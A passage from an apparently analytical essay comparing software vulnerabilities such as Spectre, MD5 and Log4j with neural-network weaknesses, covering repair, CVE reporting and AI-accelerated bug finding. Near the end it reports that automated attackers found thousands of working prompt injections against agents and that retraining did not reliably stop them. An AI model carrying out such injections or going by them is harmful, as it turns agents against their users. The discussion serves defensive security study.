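| Spread between products | Products that share the code | Models with similar data or features, even without shared code | MD5's flaw affected every product that relied on it |
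| Repair | A local change to the code | Retraining, or limits on what the model can do | Some design flaws need new hardware |
| Proof of repair | A repeated attack, sometimes a proof for all inputs | New adaptive attacks, or certificates near particular inputs | Most ordinary patches come without a proof |

Some rows matter more than others. A company can tolerate a flaw that is hard to find or reproduce, as long as someone can eventually remove it and check that it is gone.

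### The case against a sharp divide

The left-hand column makes conventional software look better than it is. Spectre and Meltdown, which became public in January 2018, were flaws in processors. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions it will need next and runs them in advance, and this left traces that let an attacker read secret data. As Lohn and Hoffman point out, the fixes took a long time to arrive and made computers slower, much as adversarial training reduces accuracy.

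MD5 had no patch either. In 2012, four years after researchers showed a practical way to exploit its collisions, the spying program Flame used a collision to pass as Microsoft software. Better algorithms had been available throughout, but replacing MD5 everywhere took years.

No one can confirm that a large program is safe by reading it from beginning to end, either. Log4j, a widely used tool for recording what a program does, gained a feature in 2013 that looked up addresses in the text it was recording. An attacker could type such an address into a login form, and the server would fetch and run the attacker's code. Log4j was treating data as instructions, as a language model does in a prompt injection. The source code was public for eight years before the flaw became widely known in December 2021, and the first patch was incomplete.

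According to MITRE, most entries in the CWE describe insecure behaviour, largely regardless of whether it comes from code, settings or training data. MITRE therefore considers the distinction between instructions and data less fundamental than many AI researchers do. Musser and colleagues likewise do not see weaknesses in deep networks as different in kind from other vulnerabilities, and they recommend extending existing security procedures to cover them.

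The comparison with other software seems right for protections around the model. CERT/CC wrote that a machine-learning tool "is not different from other software in this regard", and narrow permissions protect both. This similarity is also a good reason to keep one database and one reporting system instead of building separate ones for AI.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to repair. Log4j's maintainers eventually switched the feature off, after which no text could trigger it. MD5 users could switch to another algorithm that did the same job. Spectre is the most similar to the weaknesses of neural networks, because the flaw is a side effect of a technique that makes processors fast, and designers have been reluctant to give up that technique. Image classifiers similarly get some of their accuracy from the patterns that make them fragile. Flaws that are hard to repair are therefore unusual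 in conventional software but normal in neural networks.

### What faster discovery achieves

In 2026, AI systems began finding conventional software bugs faster than people could deal with them, which gives a rough test of how much a local repair helps. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* proposes a special role for the leading AI companies because they may find flaws faster and in greater numbers than the existing process was built to handle.

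More than 700 people registered for a forum on the subject on 30 July. According to the CVE Program's notes (2026), maintainers of free software complained of duplicates, false alarms and long machine-written reports about flaws that didn't exist. Ben Edwards of the firm Empirical Security saw signs of recent growth in published CVE records, although AI doesn't account for all of it, because more organisations now report flaws. Several speakers said that finding bugs had become easy and that checking and fixing them was now the bottleneck.

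AI also helps fix bugs. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One told the forum that reviewers didn't need to change about 80% of the AI-written fixes under discussion. He also said that engineers can spend longer arguing about whether a flaw is exploitable than it would take to fix it. The 80% figure comes from one company and doesn't show how many of the fixes later failed. A contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, produced a clearer count. In its August 2025 final, automated systems found 54 bugs that the organisers had planted, and patched 43 of them.

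Each of those patches, if correct, permanently removes a bug for everyone who installs the update. Developers can therefore fix even a thousand reported bugs one by one, though the work may be tedious.

Automated attackers are just as productive against language models, but their discoveries lead to less improvement. In the PIPETTE tests, they collected thousands of working prompt injections, but training an agent on a larger collection did not reliably make it safer. More varied examples did help. Even then, the developers had to run new attacks to find out whether the training had worked, and those attacks still succeeded on some tasks.
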